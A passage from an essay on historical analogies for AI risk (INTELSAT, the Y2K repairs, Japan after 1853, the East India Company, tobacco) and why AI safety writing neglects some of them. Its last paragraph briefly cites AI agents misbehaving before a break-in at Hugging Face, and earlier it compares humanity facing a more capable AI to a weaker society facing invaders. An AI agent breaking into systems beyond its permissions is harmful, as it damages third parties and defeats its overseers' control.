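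Other differences make the INTELSAT bargain harder to repeat. AGI would have far more important military uses than communications satellites, and private companies own most of the AI technology. The United States also depends on Taiwanese and Dutch firms to make advanced chips, whereas it needed no ally's technology to build satellites. That dependence gives its allies more reason to expect a fair share, but they might also hold out longer for better terms. Forethought doesn't take a position on whether countries should build AGI together.

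### Disasters that people avoided

Cases where people prepared and little happened are useful to consider alongside lists of disasters. The year 2000 problem is one of the largest. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their software. In 1998 the United States passed a law that limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, to encourage them to share what they had found.

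When the year 2000 came, there were few serious failures. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Y2K repairs may have prevented much worse problems, or there may have been little to prevent. Italy and several other countries spent far less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But countries that started late could copy other people's solutions, and many of them used American software that its makers had already fixed. Success against AI risk could be equally hard to recognise. If developers spent heavily on safety and no disaster followed, critics would say the danger had never been real.

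People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes cite the year 2000 problem as an earlier false alarm, and a few forum posts treat it as a success, but it seems to have rarely been studied in detail for AI safety. The comparison is limited mainly because engineers understood this fault, knew the exact date on which it would matter and had nothing to gain by leaving it in place, none of which is true of AI. The case is better evidence that thousands of organisations can coordinate repairs than that they would agree a danger exists.

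Japan avoided a different kind of disaster. In July 1853 four American warships, with far better guns than Japan had, arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers already knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. They gave way and signed treaties that limited Japan's power to set tariffs and to try foreigners in its own courts. Some regional lords tried to drive the foreigners out by force, but after Western ships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864, the lords began buying Western weapons and learning from their enemies. Men from these regions helped overthrow the shogun's government in 1868. The new rulers hired foreign experts, sent officials abroad to study, and introduced conscription. Japan regained authority over foreigners on its soil in 1899 and defeated Russia in 1905.

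Kokotajlo and Zabel asked how weaker societies lost to better-armed invaders, but Japan was a weaker society that did not lose. Its rulers had heard of China's defeat, a kind of warning that the Incas lacked. The bombardments were also warning shots that changed people's behaviour. The case is hard to find in AI safety writing, apart from a forum comment comparing it to the conquistadors' invasions.

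Japan's modernisation is a hopeful case, but people facing a more capable AI couldn't copy it. Japan could buy the same ships as the Western powers and hire people who knew how to build them, whereas humans can't become superhumanly intelligent by studying. The Western powers mostly wanted trade, and their technology did not improve tenfold while Japan was catching up. Japan's success was also unusual. Egypt and China tried to modernise their armies in the nineteenth century too, but Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and Japan defeated China in 1895.

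The table shows what each case would add to current threat models.

| Case | What fails | Who acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol and tobacco | A useful product slowly harms millions while its makers dispute the evidence | Companies and the scientists they pay | Outside access to company data, and a duty to report harm |
| East India Company | A government depends on a company until it can no longer remove it | Company agents whom the owners can't supervise | Limits on how much state work one supplier may do, and no shares for the officials who oversee it |
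| Encryption controls | People copy the controlled thing and reject the rules | Researchers, businesses and hobbyists | Use the delay to prepare defences, and control hardware where possible |
| INTELSAT | The leading country builds alone and others set up rivals | Allied governments | Shared ownership, agreed while one country is still ahead |
| Year 2000 problem | A known fault stays in software that everyone uses | Thousands of ordinary organisations | A common deadline, and legal protection for honest disclosure |
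| Japan after 1853 | The weaker side learns too slowly | The society under threat | Study other people's defeats and build up strength early |

### Why some cases go unused

Slow harm and successful prevention have no single day to remember and often no hero. This may explain why few people tell stories about preventing Y2K computer failures. Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers study some effects less because those effects are difficult to measure. That would also make historical examples of such effects seem less relevant.

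Language may explain some of the neglect. Casper and colleagues note that English speakers dominate AI research, and much of the evidence on Japan's modernisation is in Japanese. But language can't explain why so few people use the East India Company as a case, since it left an enormous archive in English.

Researchers' academic training could also matter. Many people in AI safety studied computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and they can identify more easily with physicists who foresee a terrible weapon than with tax collectors in Bengal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is a small test of this, because it draws on law and political science as well as computing. Its three main cases are the early internet, tobacco and the oil industry's research on climate change, and it also discusses pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. None of these is a canonical case in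 AI safety. The difference may come from the report's purpose more than its authors' training, since a state government can regulate products but can't negotiate an arms treaty.

### Ordinary harm and extinction

AI safety researchers can reasonably defend leaving some of these cases out. Their field is small, and experts in public health, consumer law and AI ethics already study the everyday harm that products cause. If AI safety researchers aim to prevent extinction, they may learn more from extreme events than from cases like cigarettes.

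The second part of this defence is weaker than it sounds, because no historical case comes close to extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 observation that the largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, including about 60 million in the Second World War. Ordinary products can also kill more people than dramatic events do. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. A case is useful for its causal mechanism, and the death toll is a poor guide to that.

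The defence is much stronger when it comes to timing. Remedies that work only after the harm, such as lawsuits by smokers' families or the eventual bans on leaded petrol, are of little use against extinction, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. Disclosure could still help, because a developer is likely to know about a dangerous system before anyone else does, however quickly the harm would follow. For example, OpenAI could have seen that its agents were misbehaving before the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could not.
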